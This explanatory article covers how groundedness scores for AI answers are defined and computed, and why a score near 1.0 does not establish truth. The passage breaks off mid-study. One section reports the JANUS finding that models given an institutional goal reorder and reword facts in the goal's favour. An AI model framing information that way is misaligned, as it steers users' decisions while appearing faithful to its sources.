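# Groundedness scores for AI model outputs: what a score near 1.0 does and does not establish about factual accuracy

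## What does a groundedness score measure?

A groundedness score measures how well a given source supports a piece of machine-written text, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The source may be a document from the user, passages that a search system has retrieved, or the pages that an answer cites. Companies use these scores to check chatbots that answer from internal documents. Researchers use them to compare summarizers and search assistants, and to clean datasets written by language models. In most current systems, a language model called the judge reads the source and the answer and decides whether the source supports the answer. Because the score only compares the answer with the source, it doesn't establish whether the answer is true.

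Suppose a tourist leaflet reads, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Workers completed it in 1899." The year is a misprint for 1889. A user gives the leaflet to a chatbot and asks where the tower is and when workers completed it. The chatbot might give any of these four replies.

| Reply | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower stands in Paris. | Yes | Yes |
| Workers completed it in 1899. | Yes | No |
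| Workers completed it in 1889. | No | Yes |
| Workers completed it in 1925. | No | No |

An answer is grounded if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. A factually accurate answer can therefore be ungrounded if the source doesn't support it. Suppose a model uses its training data to correct the leaflet's date of 1899 to 1889. Most users would welcome the correction, but a judge that works properly will mark it as ungrounded. The same judge will mark 1899 as grounded because it matches the leaflet.

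A claim is a single checkable statement, and most real answers contain several. "The tower stands in Paris, and workers completed it in 1899" contains two. The leaflet supports both, so the answer scores 1.0 even though the date is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, notes that a response can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect if the source is wrong.

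### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) provides the definition of "supports" that later benchmarks refer to, under the name Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, a set of parts of some larger body of text, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia, if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The definition also fixes the time at which the hearer interprets *s*, because the truth of some statements changes over time. A source that dates George Harrison's death to 29 November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" today, but did not support it in 2010.

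The paper's main example is also about Harrison. A user asks a chatbot for Harrison's first solo album, and the chatbot names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply on its own because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. The hearer must first use the conversation to turn it into a standalone statement, namely that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this paraphrase an explicature, a term from linguistics, and apply the "according to" test to it.

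The source in the example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, but not his age. The hearer has to work out that Harrison turned 25 in February 1968 and was still 25 that November, and that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. AIS allows both steps, so the reply is attributable.

In full, the definition has four conditions:

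1. The system supplies the source parts *P* along with the statement.
2. The statement is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a declarative sentence that stands alone.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*" followed by the explicature.

Questions and commands therefore fall outside the test altogether.

Rashkin and colleagues list some cases where it is hard to decide how much inference to allow. For example, a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the reader already knows that those films make up the trilogy. In other respects, their instructions to human raters were strict. A document that gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened does not support "late 1904", and one unsupported detail fails the whole answer.

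The generic hearer is an idealization, and real people disagree about whether a passage supports a statement. Nine trained annotators rated attribution, five per item, and across four datasets any two of them agreed between 88% and 92% of the time. Two of the researchers then rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, and where they disagreed with the annotators, they were usually stricter. For instance, the annotators accepted a passage as support for a statement about a charity fund that John Mayer created, but the researchers did not. The statement gave his full name while the matching sentence in the passage had only "mayer", which may leave some doubt about whether both refer to the same person. The boundary between grounded and ungrounded is therefore slightly unclear even to people, which limits how precise any automatic score can be.

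### What the definition leaves out

Rashkin and colleagues explicitly decline to judge factuality, and their instructions told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. They say that determining whether a statement is true would require a separate assessment of the source's quality alongside the AIS rating. They describe verification against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for good generated text. Even "necessary" is arguable, because the corrected year for the Eiffel Tower fails the test but is the most useful date in the table.

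The definition doesn't cover relevance either. One user in the study asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, and the model replied with a list of its leading bands. The annotators correctly marked the reply as attributable, because the source supported all of it. For the same reason, Microsoft lists groundedness, relevance and completeness as separate evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

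There are both principled and practical reasons to leave truth out of the score. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checking methods, also requires a text to be faithful to its source regardless of whether it is correct in the real world. It argues that judging real-world truth depends on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs, whereas comparing two texts is a better-defined task. In practice, a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants the terms of that contract, mistakes included. Microsoft, in its guide to evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, notes that when source data contains false information by design, keeping to the source may matter more than being correct.

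### Groundedness, faithfulness, hallucination

The same measurement goes by several names. Microsoft treats "groundedness" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. According to *GSAR* (2026), which surveys the available evaluators, the software library Ragas calls the supported fraction of an answer's statements "faithfulness", while TruLens reports "groundedness". "Attribution" is the usual word where a system points to its sources, and "support" is common in work on answers with citations. Summarization researchers tend to use "factual consistency". *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

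Groundedness metrics differ in their standards as well as their names. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation of a commercial checking service, the source must wholly entail a claim. "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails entirely because the year is wrong, even though the names are right. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses a far more lenient standard for a metric it calls "Factual Accuracy". Its prompt instructs the judge to accept a statement if any part of it has relevant content in the source document, so a document that named Google's founders without giving a date would be enough for the 1975 claim to be accepted.

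Microsoft's guide uses "grounded" even more loosely. Its example of a response that is "grounded but factually incorrect" is the statement that Einstein developed quantum mechanics, drawn from a text that mentions Einstein and quantum mechanics separately. Under AIS that response is ungrounded, because nobody could truthfully say "according to this text, Einstein developed quantum mechanics". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* accepts support from a verifiable external reference as well as from the supplied text. The corrected Eiffel Tower date would therefore count as grounded, because an encyclopedia would confirm it.

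The most misleading habit is to call a response "factual" or "accurate" when the score shows only that a source supports it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "factuality score" for which a judge labels a response "accurate" if the user's prompt, including a supplied document, supports every claim that needs support. The paper distinguishes factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to world knowledge and states that the benchmark covers only the former, but people who see only the ranking miss that warning. Google Cloud describes its support score as an indication of a response's "overall accuracy". By that measure, a response that says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 is accurate if its source gives that date, although the tower was completed in 1889.

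The meaning of "hallucination" has changed the most. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. When language models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to mean false statements about the world. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

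Current papers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and notes that a common alternative definition is text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating hallucination from factuality. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model has to answer from that document and says "Paris", its answer is factually correct but still a hallucination. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 would not be hallucinating if it named Tokyo as the latest host, even though that answer is wrong by late 2024.

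Even the standard division of hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" has changed its meaning. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any departure from the input, including additions, and "extrinsic" for departures from the training data. If the chatbot with the leaflet had added that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, that would be extrinsic in the older sense and intrinsic in the newer one. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow the newer usage in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and point out that under it a hallucination can be factually correct.

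*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses another pair of names for the errors, "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations, and says that the lack of standard terms makes hallucination rates hard to compare. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should specify what it counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. This would settle the Sherlock Holmes case once the evaluator had chosen an authority. It would still differ from groundedness, because a claim that the source doesn't address is unknown under Liu and colleagues' proposal but fails under AIS.

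### Why a model does the judging

Human checking is slow. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' AIS study, when the annotators knew the task well, they took an average of 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer and 264 seconds to rate a news summary. With five raters per item, a thousand summaries would take about 367 hours, or just over nine weeks of full-time work for one person. Even modest evaluations can be that large. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) covers 45 systems and 36 queries, which makes 1,620 answers if every system answers every query, each with citations to check. A live service produces far more answers, and each must be checked before the user sees it, which Google Cloud promises to do in under half a second.

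Earlier automatic methods used less computation than general language models. Counting the words an output shares with its source works badly because a single wrong number barely changes the count. For example, one summary in *TRUE* gives the American activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, while the source text gives it as 92. Smaller models trained to decide whether one text entails another did much better in *TRUE*'s comparison, but every method struggled with long inputs. Jacovi and colleagues, whose documents run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), found that specialized classifiers were limited by either the length of text they could process or their reasoning ability. A general language model can process the whole document and follow written instructions about what counts as support.

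None of this shows that the judge model's verdicts are right. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) credits earlier research with showing that language models are a workable substitute for human preference at scale. But people may well prefer a fluent answer that its source does not support, and the same paper notes that fluency and faithfulness are only weakly correlated. In 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* still treated it as an open question whether a model could replace a human judge of support.

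Model judges are nonetheless widely used. Their most familiar use is in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches a collection of documents and gives the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer. In RAG, the source is the retrieved passages. For a summary, it is the original article, and for a search assistant, it is the cited pages.

Groundedness scores are also used to filter machine-written training data. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can have a model write questions and answers from a company handbook, then check each answer against the passage it came from, with a threshold of 0.7 in its examples. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* describes a stricter design that breaks each response into claims and verifies them one by one. *FineInstructions* (2026) works at the scale of pretraining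 datasets. Its small judge model grades how well each answer addresses its question on a scale of 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 4, which in practice also removes answers that are not grounded in the source document. If the handbook contained a mistake, an answer that repeated it would pass a groundedness filter, and a model trained on that answer would learn the mistake as correct.

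## How is the number between 0 and 1 produced?

At least five procedures produce scores that people report as groundedness. They count different things, so the same number means something different under each. None of them needs ground truth, an answer already known to be correct. In Databricks' product guide, *Built-in LLM judges*, the correctness judge requires ground truth, but the groundedness judge does not.

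| Procedure | What 1.0 asserts | What 0.9 asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | The judge found support for every claim. | The judge found support for nine claims in ten. |
| Pass rate of whole answers | The judge found no unsupported claim in any answer. | The judge found at least one unsupported claim in one answer in ten. |
| Rating from 1 to 5, rescaled | The judge gave every answer a 5. | The ratings average 4.6. |
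| Number on request | The judge wrote "1.0". | The judge wrote "0.9". |
| Model probability | The model put all its probability on "supported". | The model put 90% of its probability on "supported". |

### Counting supported claims

The best-known version of the claim-level score comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, the paper behind the software library of that name. It uses two prompts. The first gives a language model the question and the answer, and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives it the source and the list of statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a Yes or No for each one. The score is

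F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge marks as supported. If the chatbot with the misprinted leaflet says that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and that workers completed it in 1889, the answer contains two statements. The leaflet supports only the first, so F = 0.5.

A single answer can score exactly 0.9 only if its number of claims is a multiple of ten. An answer with four claims can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. One unsupported claim therefore lowers the score of a short answer much more than that of a long one. If every other claim is supported, an answer with two claims scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty claims scores 0.98.

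Google Cloud's checking service also returns a "support score" from 0 to 1, but its documentation says only that the score "loosely approximates" the fraction of grounded claims. A score of 0.9 is therefore an estimate, and nobody can work out from it how many claims were grounded.

### Passing or failing the whole answer

The response-level score is stricter, because one unsupported claim fails the entire answer. FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark, works this way. It contains 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 kept private to protect the integrity of the ranking. Each prompt combines a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run to 32,000, and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. Hired writers composed the requests for summaries, rewritten documents or answers to questions. In one, the user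 wants the outcomes for three kinds of complication from a study of pregnancies in women over 40. The writers were told to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

Three judge models each pass or fail every response. A judge's score is the percentage it passes, and the published figure is the average of the three scores. That average can hide large differences between the judges. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash received 91.4% from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 84.9% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 82.0% from GPT-4o.

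A model could score well under this rule by saying almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the reply that the company "faced challenges" contains no unsupported claim, but it is useless. The judges therefore also check whether each response addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three find that it does not. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that uses the same prompts but two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly different judging instructions, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

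In the first version, all three judges label every sentence, though the third does so before giving a final verdict. The same labels could have produced a share of supported sentences instead of a pass or fail, so the two kinds of score differ here only in how the labels are combined.

Long answers are less likely to pass when every claim must be supported. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and an answer with thirty claims passes about 55% of the time. The claim-level score would average 0.98 in both cases.

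### Rating on a scale

In a third approach, the judge chooses a rating. The groundedness evaluator in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* returns a whole number from 1 to 5 and by default passes any answer that scores 3 or more. A common way to convert such a rating *s* to a 0-to-1 scale is (*s* − 1)/4, which turns the five ratings into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and puts the default passing threshold at 0.5.

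An average score of 0.9 can come from very different sets of ratings, although no single answer can score 0.9 on this scale. Six 5s and four 4s average 4.6, which rescales to 0.9. Nine 5s and one 1 give the same result. The score also depends on the rescaling formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by the maximum, so an average of 4.6 becomes 0.92 and the worst possible answer scores 0.2 instead of 0.

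The meaning of a 4 depends on the judge's instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes a prompt for judging general answer quality that reserves the 5 for responses with no notable flaw. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), the judge is told to rate news summaries on "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source", but the prompt doesn't define the individual ratings. On Microsoft's scale, a low score can mean that the response contains fabricated content or that it is irrelevant to the question. Microsoft also sells a stricter evaluator, Groundedness Pro, which returns True only if the source supports everything in the response. A response with one small fabrication could plausibly get a 4 on Microsoft's scale and a False from Groundedness Pro.

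Judges can disagree even when they follow the same detailed instructions. In *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark for how well chatbots use the memory of earlier conversations, two judges rated 1,717 answers from 1 to 10 under a prompt that tied the ratings to explicit levels of severity. They gave the same rating 43% of the time and were within one point of each other 83% of the time. When ratings from 1 to 10 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a one-point difference becomes about 0.11, enough to turn a 1.0 into a 0.89.

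### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a score. Es and colleagues used this as a baseline. They prompted the judge to penalize any claim that it could not deduce from the source and to give a score from 0 to 10, but they didn't specify how large the penalty should be. A score of 9, or 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale, might mean that nine in ten claims are supported, that the judge is 90% sure the whole answer is supported, or that the answer is very good. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, and they would need to test whether it works as a probability.

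The experiment used 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page and once without it, and human annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair. Counting supported claims picked the annotators' choice 95% of the time, while the baseline, asking for a score, picked it 72% of the time, with ties broken at random. The judge was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the gap may be a different size today.

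*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that models asked for a score usually return whole numbers, even when the prompt explicitly asks for decimals, and that on some tasks they give one number, such as 3 out of 5, most of the time. Many answers therefore get the same score even though some are better than others.

### Reading a probability

Their remedy was to look at the probabilities behind the judge's reply. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. G-Eval multiplies each rating *sᵢ* by its probability *p*(*sᵢ*) and adds up the results:

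score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

If the judge gives 70% to a 5, 20% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the score is 3.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 4.6, which rescales to 0.9. A judge that gives 90% to a 5 and 10% to a 1 also produces a 4.6, despite the 10% chance it assigns to the lowest rating. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per answer and used the frequency of each rating as its probability.

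The weighting makes the score finer, but not necessarily more accurate. On a set of news summaries that people had rated for consistency with the article, the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings was 0.507 with the weighting and 0.501 without it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.) The weighting can also produce a number that the judge would not have output. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the method to a 0-to-100 scale for how well responses fit human values, and gives the example of a judge that assigns a probability of 60% to 30 and 40% to 40, which produces a score of 34.

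Other systems use the probability of a single verdict. According to NotesByLex's *UniEval*, UniEval asks a specially trained model one yes-or-no question for each quality and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Entailment classifiers return the probability that the source implies a claim. A 0.9 from either kind of model means that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to "supported", not that the source supports 90% of the text.

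The scale can also run the other way, with higher values indicating a likelier hallucination. All six detection methods compared in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) return a number from 0 to 1 on this kind of scale, so an answer without hallucinations should score near 0. Three of the six gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones when checking the output of small models.

### One set of errors, several scores

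Suppose a system writes 100 answers with 10 claims each, the source fails to support 20 of the 1,000 claims, and the judge makes no mistakes. The claim-level score is 980/1,000 = 0.98 however the errors are distributed, but the other figures depend on whether the errors are spread out or concentrated. For the ratings in the table below, assume the judge gives a 5 to a fully supported answer, a 4 to an answer with one unsupported claim, and a 1 to an answer with no supported claims.

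| Figure | One error in each of 20 answers | All 20 errors in 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level score | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Response-level score | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Lowest score of any single answer | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average rating, rescaled by (*s* − 1)/4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Share of answers rated 3 or more | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With the errors spread out, a developer could truthfully report 0.80, 0.95, 0.98 or 1.00 for the same 100 answers. The response-level score makes spread-out errors look much worse than concentrated ones, while the share of answers rated 3 or more makes the spread-out errors look slightly better. Which pattern is worse depends on the use. Twenty contract summaries with one invented clause each may do more harm than two that are obviously about the wrong contract. For a medical chatbot, two answers with no basis could be more dangerous than twenty with one unsupported claim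 each.

The claim-level score stays at 0.98 only because every answer has the same number of claims. If the number varies, the score can depend on whether the evaluator pools all the claims or averages the scores of individual answers. For example, if one answer has 19 claims, all supported, and another has a single unsupported claim, the pooled score is 19/20 = 0.95, but the average of the two answers' scores is 0.5.

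### Choices that move the figure

The score depends on how the answer is divided into claims before the arithmetic begins. Suppose the chatbot with the leaflet answers, "The tower stands in Paris, by the Seine, and workers completed it in 1899." The leaflet doesn't mention the river, so a judge that labels whole sentences will mark this one unsupported, for a score of 0. The sentence scores 0.67 if it is split into three claims (Paris, the Seine and 1899). If the model splitting it also lists "the tower is complete" and "workers built the tower" as separate claims, the score rises to 0.8. Ragas prompts the model for "one or more statements" per sentence, so the model determines how many there are.

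The score also depends on how opinions, greetings and common knowledge are treated. The sentence-labelling prompts of Jacovi and colleagues have a separate label for opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, which need no support. Under another of their prompts, a passage with nothing to verify counts as accurate. Their strictest prompt allows the judge to use common knowledge only where it is "truly trivial". According to a copy of its interface file on Rust Digger, Google's service neither checks nor scores claims that it classifies as not needing grounding. Suppose an answer has six supported sentences, two unsupported sentences and two pleasantries. It scores 6/8 = 0.75 if the pleasantries are exempt, 8/10 = 0.80 if they count as supported and 6/10 = 0.60 if they count as unsupported.

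It is harder to decide how much inference to allow. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims "can be inferred from the context", which would let a judge work out George Harrison's age from his date of birth and the date of his album. The strict prompt in FACTS Grounding requires "straightforward, indisputable" evidence, and a judge that follows it might reject the same age. Such differences in wording can affect the score more than the answers themselves do. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge on about 400 answers. Their error rates imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed a little under half of the answers with a prompt that requires double-checking every sentence, and about 97% of the same answers with a prompt adapted from another benchmark.

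The Ragas formula is undefined for an answer without claims, since |V| and |S| are both zero. This matters because a good chatbot should sometimes say that the source doesn't contain the answer. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are such refusals and the other 90 average 0.98. The overall score is 0.982 if refusals score 1, 0.98 if the evaluator leaves them out and 0.882 if they score 0. FACTS Grounding doesn't divide by the number of claims. A response with no claims passes its grounding check because it has no unsupported ones, but it can still fail the separate check on whether it addresses the request.

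The last choice is which text the judge receives. It might be everything the search system retrieved, only the passages the answer cites, or one passage at a time. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a study of answers drawn from text, images, audio and video, applies the Ragas method one document at a time because the judge can't process all of them together. If Harrison's birthday were in one document and the album's release in another, neither alone would support the claim about his age, and the judge would count a correct inference as an error.

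Shortening the reference text can also change the verdicts. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had judges label answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. On ASQA, which contains questions that need long answers, cutting each reference to roughly its first sentence lowered the judges' accuracy by 20 to 24 points. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions, it made no difference. A low groundedness score may therefore result from a missing passage rather than a fabricated claim.

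### One rating or many questions?

A single rating doesn't show what went wrong. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) proposes BinEval, a method that replaces the rating with a list of yes-or-no questions. A language model first reads the task instructions and lists what a good output must do. It then turns each requirement into questions and groups them by quality, such as coherence or factual consistency. The judge answers each question separately, and the score for each quality is the share of its questions answered "yes".

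This resembles the claim-level score, but it divides by the number of questions drawn from the task, whereas Ragas divides by the number of claims drawn from the answer. If one question is whether all the dates match the source, a summary with five wrong dates loses the same single point as a summary with one. A BinEval score of 0.9 means the output passed nine checks in ten, and what those checks cover depends on who wrote them. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models turn structured data into prose, used BinEval with its own questions about faithfulness instead of generated ones, so its scores aren't comparable with those from any other list of questions.

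According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.563, compared with 0.514 for G-Eval, on the same news summaries that Liu, Iter and colleagues used. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BinEval used a Claude model as its judge and G-Eval used GPT-4. BinEval's largest gain was on factual consistency. It did worse than G-Eval on relevance, which is hard to break into separate checks. On a second benchmark that tested only factual consistency, BinEval scored slightly higher than G-Eval.

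Cho and colleagues report that earlier judges crowd their scores towards the top of the scale, while BinEval's scores follow the spread of human ratings more closely. When a judge gives almost every answer a high score, readers can learn little about any one answer from a score near 1.0. Separate questions also make judges more consistent with one another. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 12 judge models and found that average agreement between them was 0.45 higher with yes-or-no checklists than with rating scales.

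The evidence that splitting an answer into claims makes a judge more accurate is weaker. Zhang had four judge models grade the same answers in two ways, by listing and checking each claim and by applying a single rubric to the whole answer. On ASQA, where half of the answers left out part of the reference, the rubric was 7 to 16 points more accurate, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer is missing. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference, checking each claim was 0.5 to 3 points more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant because groundedness doesn't penalize omissions, but that test was easy because every supported answer copied the reference word for word.

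Splitting can also require many more model calls. *SESSE* (2026) breaks the judge's task into sub-questions and takes repeated votes on each. In its full form, this method needed about 282 model calls per example instead of one, yet on a benchmark of general answer quality, capable judges were not significantly more accurate with it than with a single overall judgment. Cutting the number of votes from ten to two reduced the calls proportionally without any loss of accuracy, but still left more than 50 per example. The extra calls do provide a record of which checks failed.

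## Can a fully grounded answer be wrong or misleading?

A fully grounded answer can be wrong or misleading even if the judge makes no mistakes. The source may be wrong, or the claims may be vague, give a slanted picture, or fail to answer the user's question. Several 2026 studies of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, measure the gap between support and correctness.

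### False, outdated and machine-written sources

*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a false source more serious than the harmless leaflet with the misprinted date. Elliott, a reporter at the American newsroom ProPublica, was investigating a Texas businessman who seemed to have spent years failing to raise money for an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, he found the website of another of the man's companies. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world. The company was a real legal entity, but the website's contents were fictional. A search assistant's answer that repeated the employee figure and cited the site would score 1.0.

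Elliott notes that such fakes used to take considerable effort and now take almost none. Machine-written pages can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. If a chatbot invents a date, a website publishes it and a search assistant cites the website, the assistant's answer is grounded in the chatbot's error. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits the citations in AI Overviews at a time when more of the web is machine-written.

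Outdated sources can be harder to spot because they were once right. Suppose a company raises its holiday allowance from 25 to 28 days but leaves the old handbook among its chatbot's documents. Even a perfect judge will count "Employees get 25 days" as supported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI Overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. The study's judge still counted the claim as supported, though only in a loose sense. A stricter judge would have rejected it, but only because the page made clear which year it covered.

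*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, checks for such problems separately. In banking, for example, a grounded answer might rest on a document that is out of date or that the user has no right to see. One check tests whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, and another tests whether the system stayed within the user's access rights.

Sources can also contradict each other. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* mentions an overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. The overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. If one of them gave 1987, a judge that accepts support from any source would count the wrong year as grounded. Xu and colleagues label claims on which the sources conflict separately and count them as failures.

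### Right source, different question

*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes an example from its test of questions about images. The user supplies a photograph of a Mexican locomotive and asks what year it was introduced. The expected answer is 1949. The AI model replies, among other things, that the locomotive's model line was introduced in 1939. A railway encyclopedia could fully support that statement, but the user asked about one particular locomotive.

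The wording of the answer determines whether a groundedness judge catches this kind of error. If the model had replied only "1939", Rashkin and colleagues' test would have required the judge to use the question to expand the reply into "this locomotive was introduced in 1939", which the encyclopedia does not support. The full sentence about the model line passes because it is true and supported, but a hurried reader may still get the wrong year from it.

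### True statements that mislead as a whole

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models slant their answers when given a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 invented scenarios involves a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and supplies three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarized the facts twice, once with instructions to use only those facts, and once with a role and an institutional goal, such as getting more people to sign up, but no instructions on how to pursue it. The facts and their order in the prompt were the same both times.

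The 12 model configurations rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts when they had a goal. Llama 3.1 8B shifted the most on this measure, by 0.031, a net change of one fact in about eleven summaries. Order and wording changed much more. For DeepSeek v4 in reasoning mode, the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points. Its framing score, which rates each statement from −1 (worded against the goal) to 1 (worded in the goal's favour), rose by 0.30. GPT-5.4 showed no net change in which facts it included, but its framing score rose by 0.20.

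Giannouris and colleagues give an example of framing in which a summary turns a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". The figure matches the source, so a judge that checks claims one by one is unlikely to flag it. The study's five measures describe the summaries, not what readers concluded from them. Only the neutral instructions required the model to keep to the supplied facts, so some of the slanted summaries may not have been fully grounded.

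Some fact-checking schemes have a category for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) lets the judge label such claims "conflicting". One example is a claim that a statistic is at an all-time low this year, when the figure is low but the season may explain it. A judge that can only answer "supported" or "unsupported" cannot record this problem.

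### Too vague to be wrong

The reply that a company "faced challenges" is one of several examples Jacovi and colleagues give of answers that are fully grounded but contain almost no information. In another, a model is asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report, and it replies that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". Asked what caused the Great Depression, a model replies that the Depression was a difficult time with many causes and effects. The filter in FACTS Grounding is meant to catch such answers.

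The filter rejects a response only when all three judges agree, because the researchers wanted to remove only the worst cases. On a test set of 450 responses, the published error rates appear to mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 37% of the evasive responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. If so, the filter caught at most 19% of them. The judges see the request and the response but not the document, because their verdicts matched human labels less well when they had the document too. They can therefore recognize an empty answer, but they can't tell whether a fluent summary has left out the document's most important finding.

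Jacovi and colleagues report that scores fell by 1% to 5% after they filtered out responses that didn't do what the user asked. In the published averages, the drop ranges from 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The four models with the highest scores before filtering lost 2.0 to 2.9 points, while the other five lost 0.4 to 1.2, so part of the top four's lead had come from responses that the filter removed.

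### Support and correctness in the same answers

Few studies measure both whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports one that does. Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, ran the study at the request of The New York Times. It entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 factual questions with known answers, into Google and saved the AI Overviews along with the passages they cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each claim. The main results are from early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 generated the overviews.

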